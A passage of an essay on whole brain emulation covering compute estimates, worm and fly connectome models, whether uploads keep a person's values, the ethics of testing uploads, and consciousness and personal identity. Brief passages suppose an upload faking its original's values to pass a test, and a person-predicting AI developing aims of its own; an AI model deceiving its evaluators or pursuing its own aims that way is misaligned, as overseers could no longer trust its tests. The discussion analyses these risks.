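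| Task | Updating every synapse constantly | Updating only when a signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the arithmetic | 210,000 | 5,000 |
| Reading data from memory | 9 million | 4,000, or several times more if reading is inefficient |
| Storing the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |

With the cleverer program, memory becomes the limit. An emulation that learns would have to store more about each synapse, which roughly doubles the memory needed. Recording some numbers less precisely would bring the total back to about 3.5 petabytes, or just over 40,000 chips. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce it to one petabyte and a little over 10,000 chips, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would behave the same without them. Schons gives a similar figure of 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at a typical rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Newer chips have more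 memory, so fewer will be needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, for example, holds 288 gigabytes, which would cut the number by more than two thirds.

About five times human speed looks like a realistic maximum for an upload on this hardware, far below the thousand times that Moravec imagined. The chips have to exchange signals after every simulated tenth of a millisecond. At a thousand times human speed, they would have a tenth of a microsecond for each step, but a message between machines takes about a microsecond.

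### Worms

The millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a complete working emulation of the worm. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, built a model that can crawl. When its main description was published, signals in the model went from the nervous system to the body but not back, so it could not respond to its surroundings, for example by following smells, and it did not learn.

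A Chinese model called BAAIWorm completed that loop in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine electrical detail and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. However, it omits more than half of the worm's neurons, all learning, and the small proteins called neuropeptides that worms use for much of their signalling. The modellers checked five neurons against direct electrical recordings. They adjusted the strengths of the connections, which they had not measured, until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

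The wiring is a poor guide to how signals travel, even in an animal this simple. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the response in 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the wiring map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses. Sceptics often ask why anyone should expect a human emulation when there is no working emulation of a worm. Schons answers that worms are unusually hard to record because they twist and swing their heads faster than software can follow. That is a fair point about recording, but it doesn't explain how to predict signals that the wiring map doesn't show, which also occur in human brains.

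### Flies

Fruit flies have provided the best results so far. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of an adult fly's brain from the first complete map, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When neuron j fires, its effect on neuron i is

w × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, and sⱼ is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The strength of a single synapse, w, is the same throughout the brain. It was the only number that the researchers tuned, and they did so by making sugar-sensing neurons drive the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

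The model made 164 predictions about feeding and grooming that the researchers could test in real flies, and 91% were correct, which is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But it had no body, learning, hormones or direct electrical connections between neurons, and its neurons fired only when stimulated.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is Shiu's model, which exchanges signals every 15 milliseconds with a virtual body that other researchers built. Real flies have more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but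 the virtual fly uses only a handful. Two steer, one sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

Separate software moves the simulated fly's legs. Other researchers had trained it to imitate real flies. The simulated visual system sends signals to the brain, but Eon Systems calls them "somewhat 'decorative'" because they barely affect behaviour. The simulation largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

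Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues showed why trained software makes such videos hard to interpret. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body, trained a network to translate between them, and got a walking fly. Walking shows little about the brain map if another animal's map works too. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

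Eon's fly also had no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two newer maps include it. The map of a female appeared in Nature in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The map of a male has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. Its release prompted many videos in which the fly's brain seemed to play computer games such as Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations do not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber player, for instance, had learned one track and could not play others.

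Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used no training in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran the female map with the settings of Shiu's model and connected it to a body through two fixed rules, one for turning smells into nerve signals and one for turning nerve signals into steps. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of mazes. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off.

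In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating. The network supplied only one number, for how attractive the smell was. If he is right, shuffling the wires ruined the navigation by spoiling that number. Although the results seem to show that the wiring itself can find the source of a smell, they would then show only that it can judge the smell.

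Muñoz Arias also ran both maps in simulated bodies, at first without help. Sugar made the fly extend its mouthparts, and a leg pushed back when something moved it. In the male, an approaching shadow triggered the signal for take-off. Neither fly could hold itself upright, coordinate six legs or fly stably. He then replaced the simulated muscles with motors and other devices. The leg reflex survived in all 20 versions of the male's body and 19 of the female's, but walking speed varied up to threefold with the type of muscle or motor, even though he had added separate software to coordinate the legs. An upload in a new body might likewise keep its reflexes but have to relearn how to move.

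Small errors in the maps had large effects. The female turned to follow a moving pattern on one side only, because researchers had not yet identified most of the cells in her left eye. Minnick and colleagues found that any smell activated 68% of the cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and that the activity continued after the smell had gone. To correct this, they had to cut one group of connections to 15% of its original strength. The software that reads the images had also labelled an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory. Researchers could spot these mistakes because they know a lot about how flies behave and how their neurons respond. They have much less of this knowledge for the human brain, which has about half a million times as many neurons.

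### Mice and humans

No mouse connectome exists yet. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. An American programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

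Simulations can be much bigger than this, because modellers can make up wiring that they haven't mapped. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They worked out plausible connections from data about cell types and brain regions, but did not include learning in the model.

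A year earlier, researchers at Fudan University in China had simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took around ten hours. Schons explains that the chips spent much of this time waiting for signals from one another. Each neuron had about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of them. An MRI scan cannot show individual neurons, so the simulation was not an upload of him. The simulation shows that computers can handle that many neurons, but it didn't test whether anyone can copy a particular brain.

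### Uploading compared with AI

In Schons's optimistic timetable, researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would combine data from many brains, so it would not be an upload of any particular person.

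AI with general human ability will almost certainly arrive before human uploading. AI is advancing fast, while fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Uploading also needs several things that do not yet exist, including fast enough microscopes, near-perfect tracing of neurons, and a way to work out how each neuron behaves and learns.

Even with the help of such an AI, uploading would probably take at least another year, because each stage depends on the one before. The AI could trace neurons, correct errors and design experiments, but it could not speed up the chemistry. To learn how neurons change with experience, researchers would have to grow them in the laboratory, where they take one to three months to mature. They would then need to scan and run at least one whole mouse, because a mistake with a human volunteer would be fatal. Preparing the human brain would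 take several weeks however many people worked on it, and imaging it with 16,000 microscopes would take a year. Four times as many microscopes would cut this to three months. If everything worked the first time and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment, the whole sequence might take six months.

Forecasts in this field have been too pessimistic before. In 2023, just after the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars, Schons thought the idea of emulating a human brain was absurd. He now thinks the mouse map could take about five years and $100 million. Most of the improvement came from automating the tracing, the part best suited to computers. Spending on the scale of AI investment might bring similar gains in the other parts, but Schons doubts that AI will speed them up as much, because they involve handling real tissue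 in many steps that can each go wrong.

Governments could also give uploading time to catch up by stopping the development of more capable AI. The halt would have to last years, probably decades if the AI available could not do most of the uploading research, and no one could build systems cheaper and more useful than emulations during that time. Schons began studying emulation partly because he hoped it would make AI safer, but says he is now less certain, "given the velocity of AI development."

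The first people to upload themselves would therefore probably rely on AI to trace their neurons, fill in what the scan missed and judge whether the result was accurate. They would be dead before the AI made that judgment, so other people would have to decide whether to trust it.

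## Whether an uploaded brain keeps a person's values

An upload could match the original person on the day of the scan and still become a very different person within months. To keep the person's values, it has to respond as they would now and change with experience as they would have. Researchers know much less about how to copy the way a person changes.

### Present dispositions and later change

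Brains change on several timescales at once. In the brain's fast dynamics, a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and a recently active synapse becomes stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds. Over minutes and hours, repeated activity changes synapses for longer, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The update rules govern these slower changes.

The wiring and the fast dynamics together probably carry a person's present dispositions. If a patient asked Ruth, the nurse from the earlier examples, whether he was dying, her answer would depend on her existing connections. The update rules would determine what sort of nurse she became after another thousand patients.

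Most brain models so far have fixed connections. An upload of this kind might answer the patient just as Ruth would, but it could not remember the conversation or learn from it, because learning consists of changes to the connections. Its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes.

The British musician Clive Wearing came close to this condition. In 1985 an infection damaged his brain and left him able to remember new experiences for less than a minute. He still loved his wife, whom he greeted joyfully each time she came into the room, and he could still play the piano. His case suggests that values can survive without new memories. However, his brain kept changing in other ways, and he gradually learned his way around his home, which a fixed upload could not do. A fixed upload would resemble Locked Ruth because nobody could permanently change its mind about anything, but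 it would also forget new experiences.

### Slightly wrong update rules

A simple model shows how an upload could start out right and go wrong later. Suppose a number V between 0 and 1 measures how much Ruth cares about her patients. After a good shift, V rises by a(1 − V), and after a bad one it falls by bV. If a share p of her shifts are good, V settles on average at

V* = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

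With 80% good shifts and both a and b at 0.05, V settles at 0.8. Suppose the engineers mistakenly set b to 0.10, so that the upload learns twice as much from bad shifts as Ruth did. On the first day, Ruth and the upload both score 0.8. After one shift, the upload's average is 0.792, and nobody would notice the difference. After 11 shifts, it is about halfway to its new level of 0.67.

A 10% error in b would lower the final level only to 0.78, so small errors need not be disastrous. But errors can compound, because an upload that cared less might handle patients worse and have more bad shifts. If only 60% of its shifts were good, the upload with the doubled b would settle at 0.43.

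Real values are more complex than single numbers, and nobody has measured how sensitive they are to the brain's update rules. Evidence that they might be sensitive comes from studies of drugs, genes and lost sleep. The best evidence concerns antidepressants, whose effects go beyond shifting a few moral choices after one dose. In 2009 Tony Tang and colleagues reported a trial with 240 depressed adults. Patients who took paroxetine, which raises serotonin activity, reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel bad) and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. This is good evidence that a modest chemical change can alter character over weeks, though the trial relied on patients' own reports and measured temperament more than values.

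The other evidence is weaker. A night without sleep and sedatives such as diazepam both impair the formation of new memories, but neither finding reveals much about people's values. Some researchers have linked a one-letter variation in the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in how people think. But when Jennifer Barnett and colleagues pooled the studies in 2008, they found little or no effect on most tests of cognition.

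None of this evidence isolates the update rules. Diazepam, for example, acts directly on fast signals between neurons. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but their values may not survive. Frontotemporal dementia often destroys people's concern for others while they can still hold a conversation. So the survival of thought and speech doesn't show that the fast dynamics matter less to values.

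Millions of people take antidepressants for years and still love their children, so an upload with slightly wrong chemistry would probably be recognisable, though with a changed temperament. Larger errors are harder to judge because they could put an upload into states that no living brain has ever been in.

To find the right rules, researchers need to know how neurons change over time, depending on their type, state and inputs. They cannot watch this throughout a human brain, because scanning in that much detail destroys the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different times. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they would in a working brain.

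People's genes also differ, so their update rules presumably differ a little. If engineers gave every upload the same average rules, each would begin with its own memories and attitudes but learn from experience as an average person does.

### Hormones and the body

Brains also respond to chemicals from the rest of the body. Too little thyroid hormone makes people sluggish and often depressed. Men whose doctors block testosterone to treat prostate cancer usually lose most of their sexual desire. An upload has no glands, so a program would have to simulate the effects of these hormones, and someone would have to choose the levels. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current models still mostly leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave, and recordings of them in living brains are sparse.

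The choice of hormone levels could affect an upload's values. Oesterheld suggests in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that male uploads without sex hormones would tend to be more sympathetic. Some people might welcome that, but if an engineer left the hormones out to save computing time, the extra sympathy would not have come from the original person. The safest choice would be to copy each person's own levels, including their daily and monthly rhythms, and change them only when the upload asks.

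### Why matching someone's words is weak evidence

The earlier example of a language model trained on somebody's diary also shows why an upload that talks like Ruth may not share her values. Two nurses might both write in their diaries that they stayed late with a frightened patient. One stayed because she cared about him, and the other because she wanted a promotion. Their diaries could be identical, so neither would contain the information a model needs to copy the right motive. The nurses would behave differently only when kindness no longer helped their careers, and a diary might never describe such a situation.

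In an extreme case, Clive Wearing filled page after page of his diary with entries saying he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out the earlier ones. A model trained on the diary could produce convincing new entries while containing almost no information about music.

More data about the person would help. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is working with friends on approximate uploads, made by giving a language model a very long description of a person, and finds the results surprisingly good. But people tend to judge such models by how they talk. The same problem arises with a real brain scan, because an error that damaged someone's concern for others might leave their jokes and favourite phrases intact. A reviewer of *Intelligence Unbound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether an upload that can pass a "Turing-ish test" for being you would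 be you, but passing would not even show that it wanted the same things as you.

### A better test

Brain emulation has no standard test of accuracy, let alone one for values. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of brain activity. Their report doesn't cover whether personality is preserved, but testers could adapt its approach to values.

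Before the scan, Ruth would make several hundred choices with real consequences. She might give up money to spare a stranger pain, or admit a mistake nobody else had noticed. A month later she would make the choices again, because people are often inconsistent. If she repeated 85% of her earlier choices, we shouldn't expect the upload to match more than about 85%. The upload would remember taking the test, so the questions should involve amounts and trade-offs that are hard to memorise. The shock experiment described earlier, with its 172 choices, would be a good model.

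The testers would also record how Ruth's choices changed when she was tired, hungry or taking a mild drug, and then put the upload into the same states. If it chose as Ruth did when rested but, unlike her, never lost patience when tired, something in the copy would be wrong. Finally, they would run the upload for months and compare how much it changed with how much ordinary people of Ruth's age change. Running several copies through the same experiences would show how much of the result was due to chance. Agreement between the copies would prove less, since they would all share any mistake in the update rules.

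Even this test would miss some things. If a fault appeared in one situation in a thousand, 300 varied trials would miss it 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). The test could not cover situations that Ruth had never faced, such as being in charge of a million copies of herself. An upload that wanted to pass could pretend to have Ruth's old values. Because scanning kills the original, nobody could say how she would have changed if she had lived. If the upload grew bitter after six months, the copy could be faulty, or Ruth might have grown bitter anyway.

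### Running faster, copying and restoring

An accurate upload would probably not stay an exact copy for long, because people would want to improve it, as Chalmers expects.

Extra speed leaves less time for anyone to notice an upload's values drifting, though it does not change those values directly. If Ruth's upload ran five times as fast as a human brain and her family checked on it once a week, it would live through five weeks between visits. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through 19 years. It would also find ordinary conversation painfully slow and might spend its time with other fast minds, as Drifted Ruth did.

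*Alignment as uploading with more steps* is more optimistic. Its author believes that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original, and that some uploads would keep acting on their originals' wishes almost perfectly. The author concedes that an upload would drift without deliberate effort, and would have to keep studying its original to understand that person's goals. One commenter was sure their own values had changed in the past ten years, and argued that a faster copy would soon diverge. The author answered that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter rightly replied that a later self's approval is poor evidence, but this doesn't refute the author's modest claim that an upload would keep some affection for its original.

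Copying creates a different problem, because many values refer to the person who holds them. The proposal's author wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. Ruth wants to be the one who looks after her sons. Two perfect copies of her would both want this, and they could come into conflict because copying had preserved her values. Copies made for a single job and then ended might also come to care more about their whole family of copies than about any one copy. Oesterheld compares this to caring more about a species than about its individual members. He thinks arguments like this should shift probabilities by a few percentage points at most.

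Restoring an upload from a backup can undo drift, but it can undo moral growth just as easily. Restoring Learned Ruth to a backup made before she visited the farms would remove her concern for animals along with whatever fault the restoration was meant to fix. To keep the link with her values, she would need a say in which version to restore before the restoration erased her reasons.

### Editing and adding parts

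Editing can weaken the link between Ruth's old and new values much faster. Her new values still come from her old ones if she understands a change and asks for it, but not if an engineer makes it without asking her. Even an edit she wanted could have side effects, because nobody knows how to change one attitude in a brain without affecting anything else.

New parts can be safer if the upload understands them. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* recommends that an upload write its own software tools, using methods it understands, instead of attaching a large trained AI. This is sensible advice, though the author doubts that such tools would let an upload compete with ordinary AI.

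Engineers could also emulate only parts of a brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will be able to emulate some of the features that make human brains so powerful long before anyone can emulate a whole brain. A system built from these parts might plan or learn extremely well but lack human values, such as the concern for others that usually comes with those abilities in people.

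### New needs and new values

Living as software might itself change some of a person's values. In "The Values and Directions of Uploaded Minds", a chapter in the 2014 collection *Intelligence Unbound*, the Canadian transhumanist writer Nicole Olson treats uploading as a tipping point in values. Uploads could leap up the hierarchy of motivations, discard whole classes of things that people now value, and come to value things that do not yet exist. In the best-known such hierarchy, Abraham Maslow's, people attend to food and safety first, and to friendship, esteem and personal fulfilment later.

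Whether this would count as losing human values depends on why people valued the discarded things. If Ruth valued food only because it kept her alive, her upload could stop caring about food and still value everything she had valued for its own sake. But if she also loved cooking with her sons, something would be lost when the upload stopped bothering with meals.

The direction of such changes is hard to predict. Oesterheld suggests that uploads might care more about animals than people do, because they would not need to eat them. He also suggests that uploads might care less about other people's suffering, because they would rarely suffer themselves. If he is right about both, life as an upload would make Ruth's upload more like Learned Ruth in one respect and more like Drifted Ruth in another.

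### Emma

The first human emulation will probably be a composite of many brains, with no particular person's values to preserve. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company in 2080, OpenMind, that scans the brains of thousands of high-functioning volunteers. It sets many of the parameters of its emulation, Emma, to the averages across those brains.

At first, Emma's mind barely works. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and after another million or so she can think coherently. OpenMind then tests what she wants. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tries again. It also teaches her to avoid reflecting on her own values. This training takes about ten million subjective years, in slightly less than two calendar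 years. If each copy ran at five times human speed, this would take about a million copies running at once.

Emma's design is largely human, but her values do not come from the volunteers in any useful sense. An average of many brains need not have average values. If half of a group of drivers swerve left to avoid a child and the other half swerve right, the average of their choices is to drive straight at the child. Most of what Emma wants comes from OpenMind's choices about what to correct. Her approval of those values would mean little, because the company has trained her not to examine them.

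### What testers may do to an upload

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind seriously wrongs Emma by creating, destroying, hurting, deceiving, brainwashing, watching, exploiting, confining and stunting her, and by denying her a political voice. They also warn that a mind so unlike any other might suffer in ways no human can imagine. Their argument requires only that the chance Emma is conscious is too large to ignore.

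They reject several defences of the company. Giving Emma a lot of pleasure would not erase the wrongs, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise does not excuse punching her. Pleasure for a later copy also does nothing for the copies the company has deleted. OpenMind cannot easily plead self-defence, since it knowingly created the danger. It might argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise succeed first, but every company in the race could make the same argument.

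Emma could not properly consent, because OpenMind shaped the mind that would give consent and its tests rely on deceiving her. Ruth could give better consent because, before the scan, as an ordinary adult, she could agree to a limited number of staged situations without knowing when they would occur, much as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo. Her upload would then need the right to withdraw, since it has to live through the tests. The testers should avoid severe pain, and someone independent of them should be able to stop the experiment. If a copy failed, the testers should pause it and keep it safe, and repair it only with its agreement. Bradley and Saad point out that storing backups creates another problem, because someone has to make sure they are never destroyed.

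These rules would make the tests less informative, because an upload that knew some situations were staged might behave well in every situation in case it was staged. OpenMind's method is also less informative than it looks. If a faulty copy has a 5% chance of passing, by luck or by pretending, a company that kept adjusting and retesting faulty copies would have a 64% chance of getting at least one pass within 20 attempts.

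### Uploads as teachers for machines

An accurate upload could also help give AI human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the two most promising long-term approaches to safe AI are value learning, in which a machine works out what people want instead of following a list of rules, and giving the AI a human-like design. An upload could contribute to both. For value learning, a machine could ask Ruth's upload thousands of questions about what she would want in particular cases, and engineers could restore the upload to its earlier state after each answer so that it never got tired or changed its mind.

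Even an upload with fixed connections might be enough to answer short questions, and using one would avoid the problem of update rules. But it would repeat Ruth's indifference to farm animals every time, and the machine would learn that too. If uploads are conscious, answering each question would also create and end a brief conscious life.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a more direct plan, uploading AI safety researchers and running them faster. The organiser of the discussion thinks people might have better grounds for trusting an upload of a human than a language model. That is reasonable if the copy is accurate, but it also depends on who was copied. *3. Uploading* objects to the common assumption that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a perfect upload of an almost completely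 amoral chief executive would be as dangerous as any rogue AI. The author replies that there should be more than ten uploads, so that the others could restrain the bad ones, as people do now.

The author's own plan would train a new AI, without a brain scan, to predict what one person will do. At first, the AI would have recordings of that person's brain activity to help it. The trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the AI had to rely more on its own model of the person. That model might eventually become detailed enough to count as an upload. A serious difficulty, raised by Yudkowsky, is that predicting what someone will do can be harder than being that person, so the AI might have to become cleverer than the person it imitates and could develop aims of its own. The author hopes to prevent this by making prediction easy enough that simulating the person works best,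 but admits that nobody yet has a good enough theory of how such systems behave in new situations.

This plan is attractive mainly because it could start long before anyone can scan a human brain. However, the AI would still learn mostly from a person's behaviour, as the diary model learns from a person's writing, and the brain recordings would have to supply whatever the behaviour left out.

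## Whether the person and the experience survive the transfer

An upload could make every choice Ruth would have made, and change over the years as she would have, without feeling anything. It might also feel everything she would have felt and still be somebody else. Tests of behaviour cannot settle whether the upload has feelings or whether it is Ruth, so most of the evidence here is philosophical argument.

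### Consciousness, identity and values

Whether a successor is conscious, is the same person and holds the same values are three separate questions. If Ruth developed frontotemporal dementia, she would be conscious and legally the same person, but she might stop caring about her patients. A colleague who shares all her values is conscious but is not Ruth. In a deep coma, Ruth would still be Ruth but would experience nothing. If computers cannot be conscious, her upload could go on protecting her sons and telling the truth with no inner life. It would act on her values, though some philosophers would deny that it cared about anything.

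Someone who wants to go on living needs the successor to be conscious and to be the same person. They might survive a change in their values, even an unwelcome one. Someone who mainly wants human values to shape the future does not need to survive personally, but consciousness still matters to them, because a future of unconscious minds would contain no joy or relief from pain.

### The argument that uploads would be conscious

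A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Functionalism is the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. If functionalists are right, an emulation that reproduced all the relevant interactions in Ruth's brain would be conscious. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious.

Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do either. He sees no difference between the two that would explain why only neurons could. His main argument concerns gradual replacement, in which tiny machines swap a person's neurons one at a time for artificial equivalents while the person stays awake.

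1. Each artificial neuron responds to its inputs exactly as the old one did.
2. The rest of the brain therefore receives the same signals as before, and Ruth's behaviour does not change. Her behaviour includes everything she says about her own experience.
3. By the end, her experience has stayed, faded gradually or vanished suddenly.
4. It has not vanished suddenly, because then one neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If somebody insists that one neuron did, the machines could replace that neuron in ten smaller steps, and the same question would arise about each step.
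5. It has not faded, because halfway through Ruth might be seeing in black and white while sincerely believing that she saw colours. She would be alert and reasonable, yet completely wrong about her own experience.
6. So her experience has stayed, and the artificial brain is conscious.

The claim that experience could not fade is the easiest to doubt, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, blinded by damage to the visual cortex, insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, whereas Ruth would pass every eye test. A biological theorist could still accept that she was wrong and that nothing would ever reveal it. This is strange but not contradictory, and Chalmers grants that the process might conceivably turn people into zombies, beings that act normally but feel nothing.

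He also predicts that the dispute will fade in practice. Once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did, few will seriously believe that these people feel nothing. He is probably right, but people would come to believe that their friends and relatives have feelings whether or not it was true.

### Objections from biology

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that imagining perfect artificial neurons does not show that anyone could build them, or that the machines people do build would be conscious. This is a fair limit, since the argument covers only exact functional copies. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she suggests a test in which surgeons would temporarily replace a small part of a volunteer's brain that supports consciousness with a chip, then ask what the volunteer noticed. If volunteers reported a gap in their experience with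 every chip tried, that would be some evidence against conscious silicon. A normal report would be much less informative, because a chip that sent the right signals would produce one even if the experience were gone.

Supporters of integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, think ordinary computers have the wrong structure to be conscious. On their view, a brain built from billions of separate artificial neurons might be conscious, but an emulation of it would not be. If the emulation ran on the 20,000 chips that Schons estimates, each chip would do the calculations for about four million neurons. Chalmers could extend his argument by moving the artificial neurons into software one at a time. Supporters of the theory would then have to say that Ruth's experience faded or vanished along the way, although her behaviour stayed the same.

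Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) make a more sweeping objection in *Position*. They argue that experience is fundamental rather than produced by matter, and that a living body is what a subject of experience looks like from outside. In their view, a subject must make its own parts from raw materials and actively keep itself distinct from its surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A computer does neither, because factories make its parts and it stays intact without power. They compare expecting a simulated mind to be a mind with expecting a simulated storm to get the computer wet, and conclude that uploading is incoherent.

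Chalmers argues against this kind of comparison that only some properties carry over into a simulation. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. The storm comparison works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like computing, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

Bekkers and Ciaunica think experience would fade during gradual replacement. Ruth's thoughts might begin to feel mechanical or foreign, as in the psychiatric condition depersonalisation, until only a talking automaton remained. They find a partial precedent in artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But artificial limbs do not send the nerves the signals a natural limb would, so they cannot show what would happen with a replacement that did.

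Bekkers and Ciaunica describe a result that would count against their view: a person behaves normally and reports no change after complete replacement. But they also expect perfect artificial neurons to preserve behaviour, including speech, so Ruth would report no change even if they were right that her experience had gone. It is also unclear why their criterion implies that she would disappear, since the rest of her body would keep making and repairing itself.

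Functionalism seems more plausible to me, because its opponents must accept that Ruth could lose her entire inner life without any effect on what she thinks or says. But this argument does not cover the errors that a real upload would contain. Anyone considering a fatal scan would also have to take seriously even a modest chance that the biological theorists are right.

### Would the upload be Ruth?

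A conscious upload with Ruth's memories would not necessarily be Ruth. Chalmers points out that a twin who matched him molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences, but if Chalmers were killed, he would not survive as the twin.

On biological accounts of identity, a person survives as long as their living brain or body does. On psychological accounts, a person survives if somebody later has memories, intentions and a character that developed from theirs in the right way. On the philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer account, a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, provided that it is close enough. Whether a person survives uploading therefore depends on the account.

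| What happens | Biological | Psychological | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys Ruth's brain and one upload runs | Ruth dies | Ruth survives | Ruth survives |
| The scan leaves Ruth unharmed and one upload runs | Only the living woman is Ruth | Both have a good claim | Only the living woman is Ruth |
| The scan destroys Ruth's brain and two uploads run | Ruth dies | Both have an equal claim | A tie, so perhaps neither is Ruth |
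| Machines replace her neurons over ten years | Ruth probably dies at some point | Ruth survives | Ruth survives |

Philosophers are divided on what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, reported by Chalmers, 34% favoured a psychological account, 17% a biological one and 12% some further fact, such as a soul. The survey had no question about uploading, but one question described a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. On that question, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, cite a later survey in which 40% answered death and 35% survival.

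### Two copies

Suppose a scan does Ruth no harm. The upload wakes up in the laboratory, and Ruth goes home. Most people would say that the woman who went home is Ruth and that the upload is somebody else who remembers being her. But if this upload is not Ruth, it is hard to see how killing her during the scan could have made it her. This is the main argument that destructive uploading is death.

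A closest-continuer theorist can reply that the original's death does make the difference, because it leaves the upload as the closest continuer. Ruth's survival would then depend on what happened to a different body. If she had a fatal stroke an hour after the scan, the upload might become Ruth at that moment, though nothing about it had changed.

Psychological theorists cannot easily say that both are Ruth, because the two will soon lead separate lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should stop worrying about which one is the original person. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of a patient's brain into two new bodies. If only one half survived the operation, most people would say the patient had survived, since people can live with half a brain. If both halves survive, the patient cannot be identical to both of the resulting people.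 Yet it would be odd to call this death, because each half has everything it would have had if the other had failed.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. This connection consists of links of memory, intention and character between earlier and later selves, and a person can have these links with two later people at once. In one of his examples, a teletransporter sends a healthy copy of a traveller to Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Parfit thought this was about as good for the traveller as ordinary survival. Many people find that impossible to believe, since the man on Earth will still die within days and will never see Mars.

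Chalmers thinks the best reply for a defender of uploading is that the person has split into the two copies, but he notes that this leaves the copies' rights unclear. If Ruth has survived as both copies, each has a claim to her house.

Psychological connection also comes in degrees, which suits beings who change as much as posthumans would. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged, grows up to be a brave officer and later becomes an old general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. An unbroken chain links the general to the boy, though few direct links remain. Drifted Ruth is linked to Ruth in a similar way. If an unbroken chain is enough, Ruth has survived as Drifted Ruth, but if direct links matter more, most of her has gone.

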